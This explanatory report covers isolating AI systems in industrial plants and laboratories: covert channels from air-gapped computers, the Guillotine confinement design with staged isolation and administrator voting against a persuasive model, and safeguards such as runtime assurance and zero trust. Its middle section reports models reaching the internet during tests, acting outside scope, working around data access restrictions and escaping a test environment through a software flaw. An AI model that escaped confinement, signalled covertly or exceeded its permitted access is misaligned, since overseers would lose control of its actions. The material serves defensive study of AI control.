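Researchers have shown that malicious software on an air-gapped computer can sometimes send data to a nearby receiver through unintended physical signals such as heat, sound, radio waves and light. The table gives one published data rate for each of these four signals, from experiments by Guri and colleagues between 2015 and 2024, and applies the same calculation.

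| Signal | Published rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | About 114 million years |
| Sound | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | About 1 million years |
| Radio | 1,000 bits a second | 0.26 seconds | About 254 years |
| Light | 4,000 bits a second | 0.06 seconds | About 63 years |

These rates come from demonstrations under favourable conditions. The attacker must first get software onto the isolated computer and then place a receiver close enough to pick up the signal, usually within metres. An attacker who can do both may have easier ways to steal data, such as the USB drives that spies have used.

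None of the signals in the table could carry a large model out of a laboratory in a useful time, so shielding there mainly protects keys, passwords and short messages. Most plants should find forgotten cables and control removable media well before they add shielding.

SL5 requires shielding around both the protected rooms and the racks that process the most sensitive models. The racks must weaken electromagnetic signals from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of a signal's power. The rooms also have filtered power supplies, because an eavesdropper could otherwise learn something from the power line. Radio shielding does little to block sound or light, which is one reason for the soundproofing and the ban on windows.

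Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might use electromagnetic emissions to communicate secretly. The shielding would weaken the signal whether it came from a spy or the model.

### Guillotine, a design for confining the model

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) assumes that the model is the attacker. It proposes running models that could threaten humanity under a hypervisor, a supervising layer that controls what another program can reach.

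On an ordinary server, a supervising program and the program it supervises often share a processor. The supervised program can sometimes work out what the supervisor is doing from traces left in shared parts of the chip, such as its short-term memory. A capable model might use those traces to plan an escape. Guillotine gives the model and the supervisor separate processor cores and memory, and no wire connects the model's cores to the supervisor's memory.

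The supervisor can pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, or switch them off. It also sets the memory controls so that the model cannot add new code to itself while running.

The model reaches everything else through "ports", each of which gives access to one particular device. If it wants to send data over a network, it takes these steps:

1. The model writes its request in a small area of memory that it shares with the supervisor.
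2. It sends a signal to one of the supervisor's cores, which limits how often such signals can arrive so that the model cannot overwhelm it.
3. The supervisor examines the request and, if it looks reasonable, operates the network device itself.
4. The supervisor puts the result in the shared memory and tells the model that it is ready.

The supervisor can log every request and result. It resembles the gate that Pakala and Diedrich built for a water tank, but it covers every device the model uses. Both need someone to supply good rules.

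If the model misbehaves, the system can move through six levels of isolation.

| Level | What happens to the model | How the operator could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its ports under normal supervision | Not applicable |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more of them | Lift the restrictions |
| Severed | It loses all its ports but stays switched on, so that engineers can examine it | Restore the ports |
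| Offline | Machinery disconnects network and power cables, and all the cores shut down | Reconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables as it disconnects them | Replace the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | Build a new system |

Seven administrators share control. Five must agree to move the system to a less restrictive level, but three can move it to a stricter one. The unequal thresholds are meant to protect against a model that has persuaded some of the administrators. If a model had a 20% chance of persuading each administrator, and they decided independently, it would win five or more votes about 0.5% of the time, compared with 20% if one administrator had sole control. The advantage shrinks if the same argument works on everyone.

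Three administrators' votes are enough to tighten the controls, so the model would have to win over at least five of them to prevent it. The supervising software can also tighten the controls without a vote.

In a plant, the same rule could let three dishonest or mistaken administrators shut the AI system down, and if it were running the pumps, the town might lose water. The supervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and if those signals stop, the system goes offline. This is sensible for a suspect model in a laboratory, but a plant that copied it would need conventional controls to take over immediately, so that a broken cable did not interrupt the water supply.

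Guillotine is a proposed design that would need new processors and, according to the 2025 paper, would make models more expensive to run. The paper describes no prototype and reports no measurements of speed or cost. Some of the technology the design needs already exists. For example, researchers have mathematically proved that certain small supervising programs are free of whole classes of error.

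The largest gap is the misbehaviour detector, which determines when to raise the alarm. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box and only sketch how it might work. Without a good detector, the administrators might not learn that they need to vote.

### Models that reached the internet

Recent incidents at AI laboratories mostly involved much simpler failures than those Guillotine is meant to stop. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so they did not have to break out of it.

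Anthropic then had trouble establishing which of its tests had been online. Its first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, found three of the cases but missed a set of records containing the fourth. The company widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A forgotten cable in a plant may go unused for years, but an AI agent working on a task will often try whatever it can reach.

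In a separate test, the UK's AISI deliberately provided an internet connection. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

At the end of August, Anthropic described new rules for partners who test its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. By default, these tests should run without internet access, and the only outside connection should be to the model, which runs elsewhere. Before a test, the partner should ask the model to look for weaknesses in its confinement and then try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second barrier. Plants check their isolation by disconnecting and seeing what stops working, but they seldom contain a system that can test the isolation from inside.

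The rules also change how testers write instructions. Testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may be false. A model that wrongly believes it has no internet access may dismiss evidence that the systems it has found are real.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, it had submitted a form it should not have and worked around data access restrictions. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and notified the agencies.

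Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the suspension covers all internal evaluations and will last until the company is confident that it can monitor and control its agents.

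AISI has also stopped making internet access standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published two weeks after the suspension.

These changes isolate the places where models act during tests. They don't air-gap the company or its products, and wouldn't by themselves stop a thief from copying the weights. A closed test environment can also fail. OpenAI has disclosed that its models escaped from one by using a previously unknown software flaw.

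### How isolation rates in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Nuclear operators have long written them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) considers how AI developers could do the same. It rates different arguments on practicality (how soon a developer could use the argument), maximum strength (how much confidence it could give) and scalability (how well it would hold up for very powerful AI systems). It rates isolation as strong on practicality and maximum strength but weak on scalability.

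The high ratings make sense because engineers already know how to disconnect a computer, and a model that can't affect anything outside its box can't do much harm there. But people run powerful models because they want to use their output. The pump adviser can stay behind the same barriers however good its forecasts become, because it only has to send out a few numbers. A model that does research has to send out code, plans and explanations, and as it becomes more capable, the people checking them are less likely to spot a harmful one.

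## What does an operator give up by isolating an AI system?

An operator that isolates an AI system mainly gives up prompt access to security fixes and new models, along with help from vendor engineers who could otherwise monitor the equipment remotely. The operator also has to pay for computers and skilled staff that a connected plant could share with the vendor's other customers. These drawbacks are usually small for a model that predicts bearing failures and much larger for a general-purpose language model.

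### Computers and staff

A one-megabyte model for predicting generator failures can run on an ordinary office computer. At the other extreme is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even if the operator compresses each parameter to 4 bits, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes:

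3 × 10<sup>12</sup> parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes

An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the plant would need at least 19 of them just to hold the model's weights. The eight at Diablo Canyon would hold less than half of the weights.

Most plants could manage with a smaller model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to catch up with the best models of any size (*Open-weight models*). If that still holds, a plant could run a model close to last year's best on a single card.

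Staff may cost more than hardware. A vendor's support desk serves many plants, but an isolated plant needs its own people who can restart the AI server or restore an earlier model. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people can work at 40 hours each, even before holidays and illness. A plant can avoid the cost of round-the-clock cover if it can run without the AI system overnight and on weekends.

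Outside help may also be scarce in a crisis, when the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect operators to compete for the same vendors, fuel suppliers and incident responders. An operator that plans to call in the vendor's engineer may find the engineer already at another plant.

### How long should a fix wait?

An isolated plant has to choose how often to bring in updates. If vendors release fixes at random times and staff carry in all the waiting fixes on a fixed schedule, a fix waits on average for half the time between deliveries. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption that an unscreened delivery has a 0.5% chance of bringing in something harmful.

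| Schedule | Crossings a year | Average wait for a fix | Longest wait | Chance of a contaminated crossing in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 52 | 3.5 days | 7 days | 22.9% |
| Monthly | 12 | 15 days | 30 days | 5.8% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 45 days | 90 days | 2.0% |
| Yearly | 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 0.5% |

Moving from monthly to quarterly deliveries cuts the plant's crossings from twelve to four a year and the chance of contamination by about two-thirds, but the average fix waits three times as long for delivery. Testing adds to the wait on either schedule.

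Fewer deliveries may not make the plant safer, however. Suppose researchers publish 24 serious flaws a year in the AI server's software. When a monthly drive arrives, the server has two known flaws that staff have not yet fixed. When a quarterly drive arrives, it has six. Over a year, the number of times a drive meets an open flaw is the same:

12 drives × 2 flaws = 24

4 drives × 6 flaws = 24

If malware on a drive can infect the system only through a recently published flaw, the quarterly schedule gives it a third as many chances to get in as a monthly one but three times as many unpatched flaws to exploit each time, so the plant is no safer.

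Fewer crossings help against contamination that needs no software flaw, such as a tampered model or a program that a technician runs by mistake, while more frequent patches help against someone already inside, such as a dishonest contractor. A plant with a small, trusted staff and several suppliers should therefore lean towards quarterly deliveries, and one with many contractors on site towards monthly deliveries.

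A better compromise is to deliver routine updates quarterly and fixes for dangerous flaws as soon as testing is done. With two emergency deliveries a year, the plant would have six crossings of the air gap instead of 12.

AI has made it more dangerous for connected computers to wait for security fixes. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reports that people in the security industry called one month "Black October" after a run of critical flaws came to light.

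An isolated AI server is harder to attack through a web page because it doesn't open any, so somebody would have to carry the attack in. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that control systems can't keep up with attackers by patching within three days. The consultancy considers how long a system stays exposed to the internet the only timeline that its owner controls. Isolation delays patches but also makes the delay less dangerous, at least until something harmful crosses the gap.

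### Models that no longer fit the plant

An AI model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the plant changes. CISA and its partners call this model drift and list altered production processes as one cause. They don't give a typical rate, and there probably isn't one, since a model for a steady process might stay accurate for years while another might fail the day after its plant is overhauled.

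Suppose a soft drinks factory opens in the town with the AI pump adviser and raises demand for water by 15%. The adviser's training data predates the factory, so its forecasts of demand are too low. If the vendor normally corrects the model over the internet, isolation prolongs the error. Gradual drift is less of a problem, because demand growing by 2% a year would rise by only about 0.5% between quarterly updates.

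The utility may not have to wait for the vendor. The readings that show the change are already inside the plant, so a program on the AI server could compare each forecast with actual demand and add the past week's average error to the next forecast. This would correct most of the 15% after about a week. Staff could also retrain the whole model on site, but they would need the skills to do it and to recognise if the new version was worse.

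Local readings can't replace everything an operator loses by isolating an AI system. The owner of one generator sees too few failures to retrain the failure model, whereas a vendor that receives data from 200 similar machines, each failing once every two years, would see about 100 failures a year.

### Does it matter that open-weight models are behind?

An isolated plant can run any small predictive model if the vendor will supply the file. For language models, it is limited to open-weight models and commercial versions made for disconnected sites, so it usually can't use the most capable ones.

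*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to a utility that won't use a Chinese model.

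The gap is wider on some skills. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Lee and Barry (2026) in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Their Epoch AI colleagues Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. A plant's own maintenance questions are more like a private test, so an operator should expect the longer gap.

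Losing access to hosted models such as Claude or GPT makes no difference to most AI in a plant, because most of it is predictive. The accuracy of a model that reads vibration data, for example, depends much more on good sensors and records of past failures. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, which would include sorting maintenance reports.

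A troubleshooting assistant is different because it may have to combine information from several manuals and apply it to unfamiliar symptoms. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Research office tasks differ from plant tasks, but the result is a good reason to test an open-weight assistant on past faults before relying on it.

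An operator's update schedule can matter more than the gap between open and closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By Raschka's measure, a plant that installed it that day and kept it for two years would end up 794 days behind, and only 64 of those days would be due to choosing an open-weight model.

### How isolation can make a plant less safe

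Remote experts sometimes notice faults that local staff miss. A vendor's engineer who monitors many generators may recognise a faint vibration pattern as the start of a crack, while a technician at one plant has never seen it. If the operator cuts the vendor's remote connection and does not replace it, the generator is safer from hackers but more likely to break. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list "reduced external visibility" among the risks of isolation.

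Isolation also creates manual work, and manual work creates mistakes. Suppose the water utility with forty pumping stations stops sending the AI system's recommendations over its network, and operators type in a start level and a stop level for every station each evening:

40 stations × 2 levels × 365 days = 29,200 numbers a year

If they mistype one number in a thousand, they will enter about 29 wrong levels a year. A range check in each PLC would catch 2.5 metres mistyped as 25, but not as 2.3.

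Few companies are ready for long periods of manual operation. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a 2026 SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. An isolated plant still has its PLCs, so it normally needs much less manual work than a plant run entirely by hand. But if an attacker has also damaged the controllers, 48 hours is far short of the three months that Australia wants operators to prepare for.

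Staff may also bypass the isolation when it is inconvenient. If a technician urgently needs a file from the vendor and the official procedure takes a day, the quickest way to get it is to plug in a phone and use its mobile data. The plant then has an internet connection that nobody has recorded or protected. This can be worse than an official link, which would at least have a firewall and a log.

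In one reported case of such a workaround, the engineer's staff moved a laptop between the control and office networks every week. Broader evidence is less direct. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 68% of critical infrastructure leaders surveyed could not see every connected asset. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*).

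These figures show that unofficial links could easily exist, but not how many were made by staff to get around isolation. Old equipment and poor network planning could explain much of both numbers. An operator could learn more by asking staff how they bring in files when they are in a hurry, and promising not to punish them for their answers.

### The case for staying connected

The best argument for connecting an AI system is that it can learn from many plants and act on what it learns immediately. The vendor can spot a fault at one site, correct the model, and protect every other connected customer the same day. An isolated plant might receive that correction only after it has had the same fault.

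Google's data centres are probably the best-known example of gains from a cloud-based AI system. In 2018, Google reported that the system adjusted cooling equipment every five minutes and cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average. A local control system checked each command before carrying it out. The savings figure is Google's own, for its own buildings, and data centres are easier to measure and control than most industrial plants.

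Other reported gains suggest that AI is useful in plants, but they don't show that it needs an outside connection. Rockwell Automation's wastewater application runs on a controller inside the treatment plant, and PG&E's document search at Diablo Canyon runs without the cloud.

A plant can keep many of the benefits of a connection by letting data out but not in, for example through a data diode.

| What the vendor wants to do | Outgoing-only link | Full air gap |
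|---|---|---|
| Watch for a developing fault | Yes, and telephone the plant with advice | Only from old readings that staff carry out |
| Learn from this plant's readings | Yes | Yes, but later |
| Deliver a patch or new model | Staff carry it in | Staff carry it in |
| Repair the AI server remotely | No | No |
| Adjust the equipment every few minutes | No | No |

An outgoing link also shortens the time it takes to correct a model that has drifted. Suppose the vendor needs 20 days to collect readings and retrain the model, and the plant makes quarterly transfers. With a full air gap, the readings leave the plant 45 days after the change on average. The new model is ready 20 days later but has to wait for the next delivery, so it arrives after:

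45 + 90 = 135 days

If the readings leave continuously, the vendor can start at once. The model is ready after 20 days and waits another 45 on average for a delivery:

20 + 45 = 65 days

The outgoing link therefore saves 70 days without adding any inward crossings. With monthly transfers, it saves only 10 days (35 instead of 45). The drawback is that the plant's readings are now on someone else's computers.

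A plant with only an outgoing link can't reproduce Google's cooling system, because a person would have to enter new commands every five minutes, or 288 times a day. But the plant may be able to run the same kind of model on site, as the wastewater works does. Remote repair is harder to replace. If staff often need the vendor's help at night, a supervised connection that they switch on for an hour and record is safer than one made through a technician's phone.

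## Which other safeguards does isolation need?

Isolation needs other safeguards that still work when a harmful command comes from inside the plant, whether from an AI system, malware on a technician's laptop or an operator who trusts bad advice.

### Safety systems and mechanical limits

An independent safety system has its own sensor, logic and way of stopping the machine. The tank's float switch is independent because it cuts the pumps' power directly. If its signal went through the PLC first, a fault or an intruder in the PLC could block it.

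Digital safety systems need protection too. In 2017, attackers used the Trisis malware to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from CISA and its partners, includes Trisis among its historical examples and recommends keeping control and safety systems in separate network segments. It also suggests that if operators find an intruder on the safety network, an early shutdown can limit the harm to a financial loss.

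As in a robot cell, the AI system must not be able to change the safety settings. If it needs the safety system's readings, it can receive them over a one-way link.

Mechanical limits are harder to defeat because they contain no software. If the float switch fails, an overflow pipe that can carry the pumps' full output will still take the surplus water to a drain. Engineers could also set the tank's ordinary outlet one metre above the floor and fit a hand-operated valve to a lower outlet. A bad command could still leave the town's taps dry, but it couldn't drain the last metre of water, which the utility would keep for emergencies such as a large fire.

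Cyber-informed engineering applies the same thinking to a whole plant. Engineers assume that an attacker controls the computers, work out the worst physical damage the attacker could do, and change the plant's design to prevent it. Idaho National Laboratory developed the approach, and the US Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022. The approach suits AI systems well because engineers don't have to predict why the software will misbehave.

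Suppose a waterworks normally adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre of water. If its dosing pump can run at ten times the normal rate, a bad command could raise the dose to 20 milligrams. A smaller pump that can only double the normal rate would cap the dose at 4 milligrams, but this cap holds only at normal water flow. If the flow fell to a quarter of normal while the small pump ran at full speed, the dose would reach 16 milligrams, so the waterworks would also need a flow switch that cuts the dosing pump's power when the flow drops too low.

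Changes like these are cheapest while a plant is still being designed. They prevent only the damage that engineers can tie to a physical quantity, such as level, flow or pressure.

### A simple controller that can take over

Runtime assurance acts earlier than safety systems usually do, and it keeps the process running instead of stopping something at the last moment. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the process while a monitor checks how close the process is to a limit. If the process gets too close, a switch transfers control to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. According to *GURU* (2026), the design goes back to work by Sha in 2001, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft.

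The main advantage of pairing a learned controller with a monitor and a backup controller is that nobody has to prove the learned controller is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime checks particularly where a realistic learned system can't yet be completely verified. Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, but for a water tank these could be a few lines of code. All three should run on separate hardware from the learned controller, as the supervisor does in the Guillotine design for AI laboratories.

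The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to work. For a tank that must not run too low, it should switch when:

L ≤ L<sub>min</sub> + r × (c + d) + e

L is the measured water level and L<sub>min</sub> is the lowest acceptable level. r is the fastest rate at which the level could fall, c is the time between checks, d is the time the backup needs to take effect, and e is the largest sensor error.

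Suppose the ordinary outlet is at 1 metre, the level can fall by 2 centimetres a minute, the monitor checks every 5 minutes, the pumps need 10 minutes to reach full flow, and the sensor may be wrong by 10 centimetres. The backup should then take over at:

1.0 m + 0.02 m/min × (5 + 10) min + 0.1 m = 1.4 m

In the worst case, the sensor shows just over 1.4 metres when the true level is 1.3. The level falls to 1.2 before the next check and to 1.0 while the pumps start up. It then rises, as long as the pumps can supply more water than the town uses.

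The same reasoning sets a limit at the top. If the tank overflows at 5 metres, fills by at most 3 centimetres a minute, and the pumps take a minute to stop, the backup should switch them off at:

5.0 m − 0.03 m/min × (5 + 1) min − 0.1 m = 4.72 m

The learned controller can operate without restriction while the level is between 1.4 and 4.72 metres. If the backup takes over because the level is too low, it might keep control until the level reaches 1.8 metres, because otherwise control could switch back and forth every few minutes.

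This arrangement would not stop every bad decision. A start level of 1.5 metres instead of the usual 2.5 would leave the town with very little reserve but wouldn't trigger the switch. If a main then burst and the true level fell from 1.3 metres at 6 centimetres a minute, it would drop to the outlet in five minutes, before the pumps reached full flow.

Engineers could plan for the burst main by using the faster rate in the formula:

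1.0 m + 0.06 m/min × (5 + 10) min + 0.1 m = 2.0 m

The backup would then take over at 2 metres, provided the pumps could keep up with the leak. The learned controller would lose 60 centimetres of the tank, almost a fifth of its working range, which would reduce the savings from pumping when electricity is cheap.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off for mobile robots. The learned controller can operate only in conditions from which engineers have shown that the backup can recover, so a cautious proof leaves it little freedom. The researchers' design recalculates the safe region while the robot is running and chooses among several backups. In tests, it kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults. A water utility could similarly use a lower switching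 level at night, when the town draws less water.

### Authority, approval and fallback

An operator can also limit what the AI system may do. The table shows five levels of authority at the pumping station.

| The AI system may | At the pumping station | What can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read levels and flows, and raise alarms | Staff, who decide whether to respond |
| Recommend | Show tomorrow's start and stop levels | The operator who types them in |
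| Request | Ask a gate to change a level | The gate's rules, then the safety system |
| Act within limits | Set start levels between 2 and 3.5 metres | Checks in the PLC, then the backup controller and the safety system |
| Act freely | Switch the pumps on and off | The backup controller and the safety system, if the plant has them |

The NCSC would keep monitoring and analytics systems in the first two rows, observing and analysing without direct control over equipment. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar default for dangerous or irreversible actions, with authority that is limited, visible to operators and easy to reverse.

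In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners accept that some AI systems will act on controls directly, but want points where a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the equipment could trigger this intervention. For AI systems that only advise, they suggest putting recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

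The agencies' advice against letting language models make safety decisions also implies that a plant shouldn't use one as the runtime assurance monitor, which decides when the backup takes over. A language model could still help staff look up the right procedure after the switch, if they check its answer against the original.

Human approval works only if there is enough time for it, even when the approver does not over-rely on the system. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the whole delay from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the time people take to understand an alert and get permission to act. Suppose the water in the tank is 1 metre above the outlet and falling by 2 centimetres a minute, which gives staff 50 minutes. If the alarm takes 10 minutes to appear, the operator takes 10 to confirm it, a supervisor takes 15 to approve a response, and the pumps take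 10 to reach full flow, staff have 5 minutes to spare. If a main bursts and the water falls by 6 centimetres a minute, they have only about 17 minutes, so an automatic response has to come first.

An AI agent with only a few permitted actions can still be unsafe. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at KTH in Sweden trained to defend a simulated industrial network. The agent can do nothing or choose from six resets, any of which can interrupt the plant: one for each of three supervisory computers, one for each of two water tank processes, and one for everything on the supervisory and control networks.

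The agent has to infer an attack from six packet counts, so it will sometimes be wrong. If a similar agent made a decision every 30 seconds and ordered a needless reset 1% of the time, it would cause about 29 interruptions a day. The researchers left operational safety for future work. Until that work is done, a plant could require an operator to approve each reset the agent recommends.

Monitoring is easier if the AI system has its own identity in the logs, because engineers can then tell whether it or the operator changed the start level. CISA and its partners advise against letting the AI system share an identifier with a person or an ordinary machine.

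The operator also needs a way to remove the AI system without stopping the plant. The agencies recommend that the plant's safety and incident procedures include steps for bypassing or replacing it. They also want contracts to specify when certain AI features can be switched off and to give the operator control of the switch.

At the pumping station, the fallback could be a start level of 2.5 metres and a stop level of 4 metres, both stored in the PLC. The PLC would return to them if it received no valid message from the AI system for ten minutes. This is better than waiting for the AI system to report a fault, because a crashed server can't report anything. Staff should test the fallback by unplugging the server on an ordinary day.

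Many of these tools are less mature than the advice suggests. Thapa and colleagues warn that many safeguards, including those for runtime assurance and incident response, are still prototypes or adaptations from general IT. But a range check in a PLC is old technology that a plant can add now.

### What safety standards cover

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with whether protective functions work when needed. Its general standard, IEC 61508, requires evidence that a safety function will rarely fail. For a float switch, engineers can examine each part and collect failure records from thousands of identical switches. They can't inspect the logic of a large learned model in the same way, so they must rely more on testing.

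Testing alone takes a long time. To be 95% confident that a safety function fails less than once in 100 uses, engineers need about 300 realistic tests without a failure, because a function that failed exactly once in 100 uses would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.05

For one failure in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 tests. If the vendor retrains the model, the old results may no longer apply.

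Existing general standards don't comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, according to BSI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt. A technical report numbered TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), took a first step by distinguishing three uses:

- **AI inside a safety function**, such as a camera model that stops a machine when it detects a person.
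- **Conventional safety functions around AI**, such as a float switch on a tank whose pumps an AI system controls.
- **AI as a design tool**, such as a language model that drafts the code for a safety monitor.

A successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for all three, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a description of Part 1 by the German standards body DIN. It is meant to accompany existing functional-safety standards, not replace them. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of how to apply the requirements. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

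In a talk abstract, the functional-safety company exida describes the path to AI in safety systems as longer than people first expected. It leaves open whether the proposed methods are adequate or whether engineers have yet to discover crucial ones. A finished standard may therefore not settle how to certify a learned safety function.

The car industry faces the same problem. Its main safety standard, ISO 26262, grades safety functions from A to D, with D the strictest. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component that performs a grade D function with a simpler monitor, which engineers could verify to a lower grade such as B. If the monitor detects a failure, it puts the car into a safe state. The lower grade seems hard to justify if nobody can verify the AI component at all, because the monitor then provides nearly all the assurance.

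Conventional safety functions around the AI system are the most practical choice for a plant today, because engineers already know how to certify a float switch or a pressure relief valve. But the safety function must work whatever the AI system does. If the safety function's designers assumed that the AI system would never start and stop a pump 50 times an hour, they have to test that assumption or enforce it.

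### Does zero trust replace the air gap?

Zero trust is a security approach that verifies every request, wherever it comes from. On many plant networks, an intruder who gets inside can send commands almost freely, because most OT networks use neither authentication nor encryption, according to CISA. Under zero trust, designers assume that an intruder is already inside, so the network checks who is making each request, whether they have permission, and whether the circumstances look normal.

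The permissions can be very narrow. CISA's April 2026 guide, which it wrote with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, describes separate read and write permissions for individual values in a PLC. The pump adviser could be allowed to read the tank level and write the start level, but not to alter the control program. The NCSC gives the example of a sensor that may communicate with its own controller and nothing else in the same zone.

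Parts of CISA's guide support the view that zero trust supersedes the air gap. CISA and its partners say traditional defences around a network's edge are no longer sufficient, and warn that attackers can exploit a "false sense of isolation". They advise operators not to buy equipment that relies on an air gap or segmentation alone for its security. A PLC that required a valid identity, for example, might reject commands from malware that arrived on a technician's laptop.

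But the same guide describes existing air gaps as a useful starting point for zero trust, and there are good reasons to keep them. Many old controllers can't check identities, so the plant has to put a gateway in front of them or control access another way. Modern monitoring software often needs a connection to its vendor, which an isolated plant may prohibit. According to the guide, applying office-style zero trust to OT wholesale is "neither reasonable nor feasible".

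Zero trust also depends on software that can have flaws and on an identity server that attracts attackers. An air gap stops a remote attacker from reaching either. For vital systems, the case for combining zero trust with an air gap is therefore stronger than the case for replacing one with the other. A utility that can't cut the links between scattered stations has to rely more on zero trust.

Identity checks and permission limits don't establish whether a permitted command is wise, so the pump adviser could satisfy both and still set a bad start level.

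Zero trust can also create problems in an emergency. If the identity server fails while a tank is overflowing, the operator must still be able to stop the pumps. CISA and its partners call for emergency accounts, with strict records of their use. They also generally prefer digital signatures to full encryption inside the plant, because equipment can still read an unencrypted message after a certificate expires, whereas an encrypted connection might fail. This difference matters most during a long period of isolation.

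### How much does a second barrier help?

Suppose the pumping station has two barriers against a dangerous start level, a range check in the PLC and a backup controller. Each fails to stop one dangerous command in ten. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. This shared cause occurs 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Each barrier also fails for its own reasons 9% of the time, and the two separate failures coincide 0.81% of the time (0.09 × 0.09). The total is:

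0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181, or about 1.8%

The shared cause nearly doubles the risk. The next table extends the calculation to other shares and to a third barrier with the same weakness.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two barriers fail | All three barriers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

A third barrier cuts the risk by 90% if all failures are independent, but by only about 40% if a tenth of them share a cause. If half of them share a cause, the third barrier is hardly worth its cost. The utility would gain more by finding and removing the shared cause.

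Failures with a shared cause remain a problem even when each barrier is more reliable. If two barriers each failed only 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures had a shared cause, both would fail together about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. The shared cause would account for more than nine-tenths of the cases in which both failed.

These percentages describe accidents. The figure could be much higher during an attack, because an attacker who knows about a shared weakness will use it deliberately.

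Identical equipment is a common source of shared failures, so two copies of the same AI model are a poor check on each other. According to *GURU*, the main concern in nuclear plants is a software fault that appears in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar point about learned components and recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

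At the pumping station, the range check and the backup controller could share several weaknesses:

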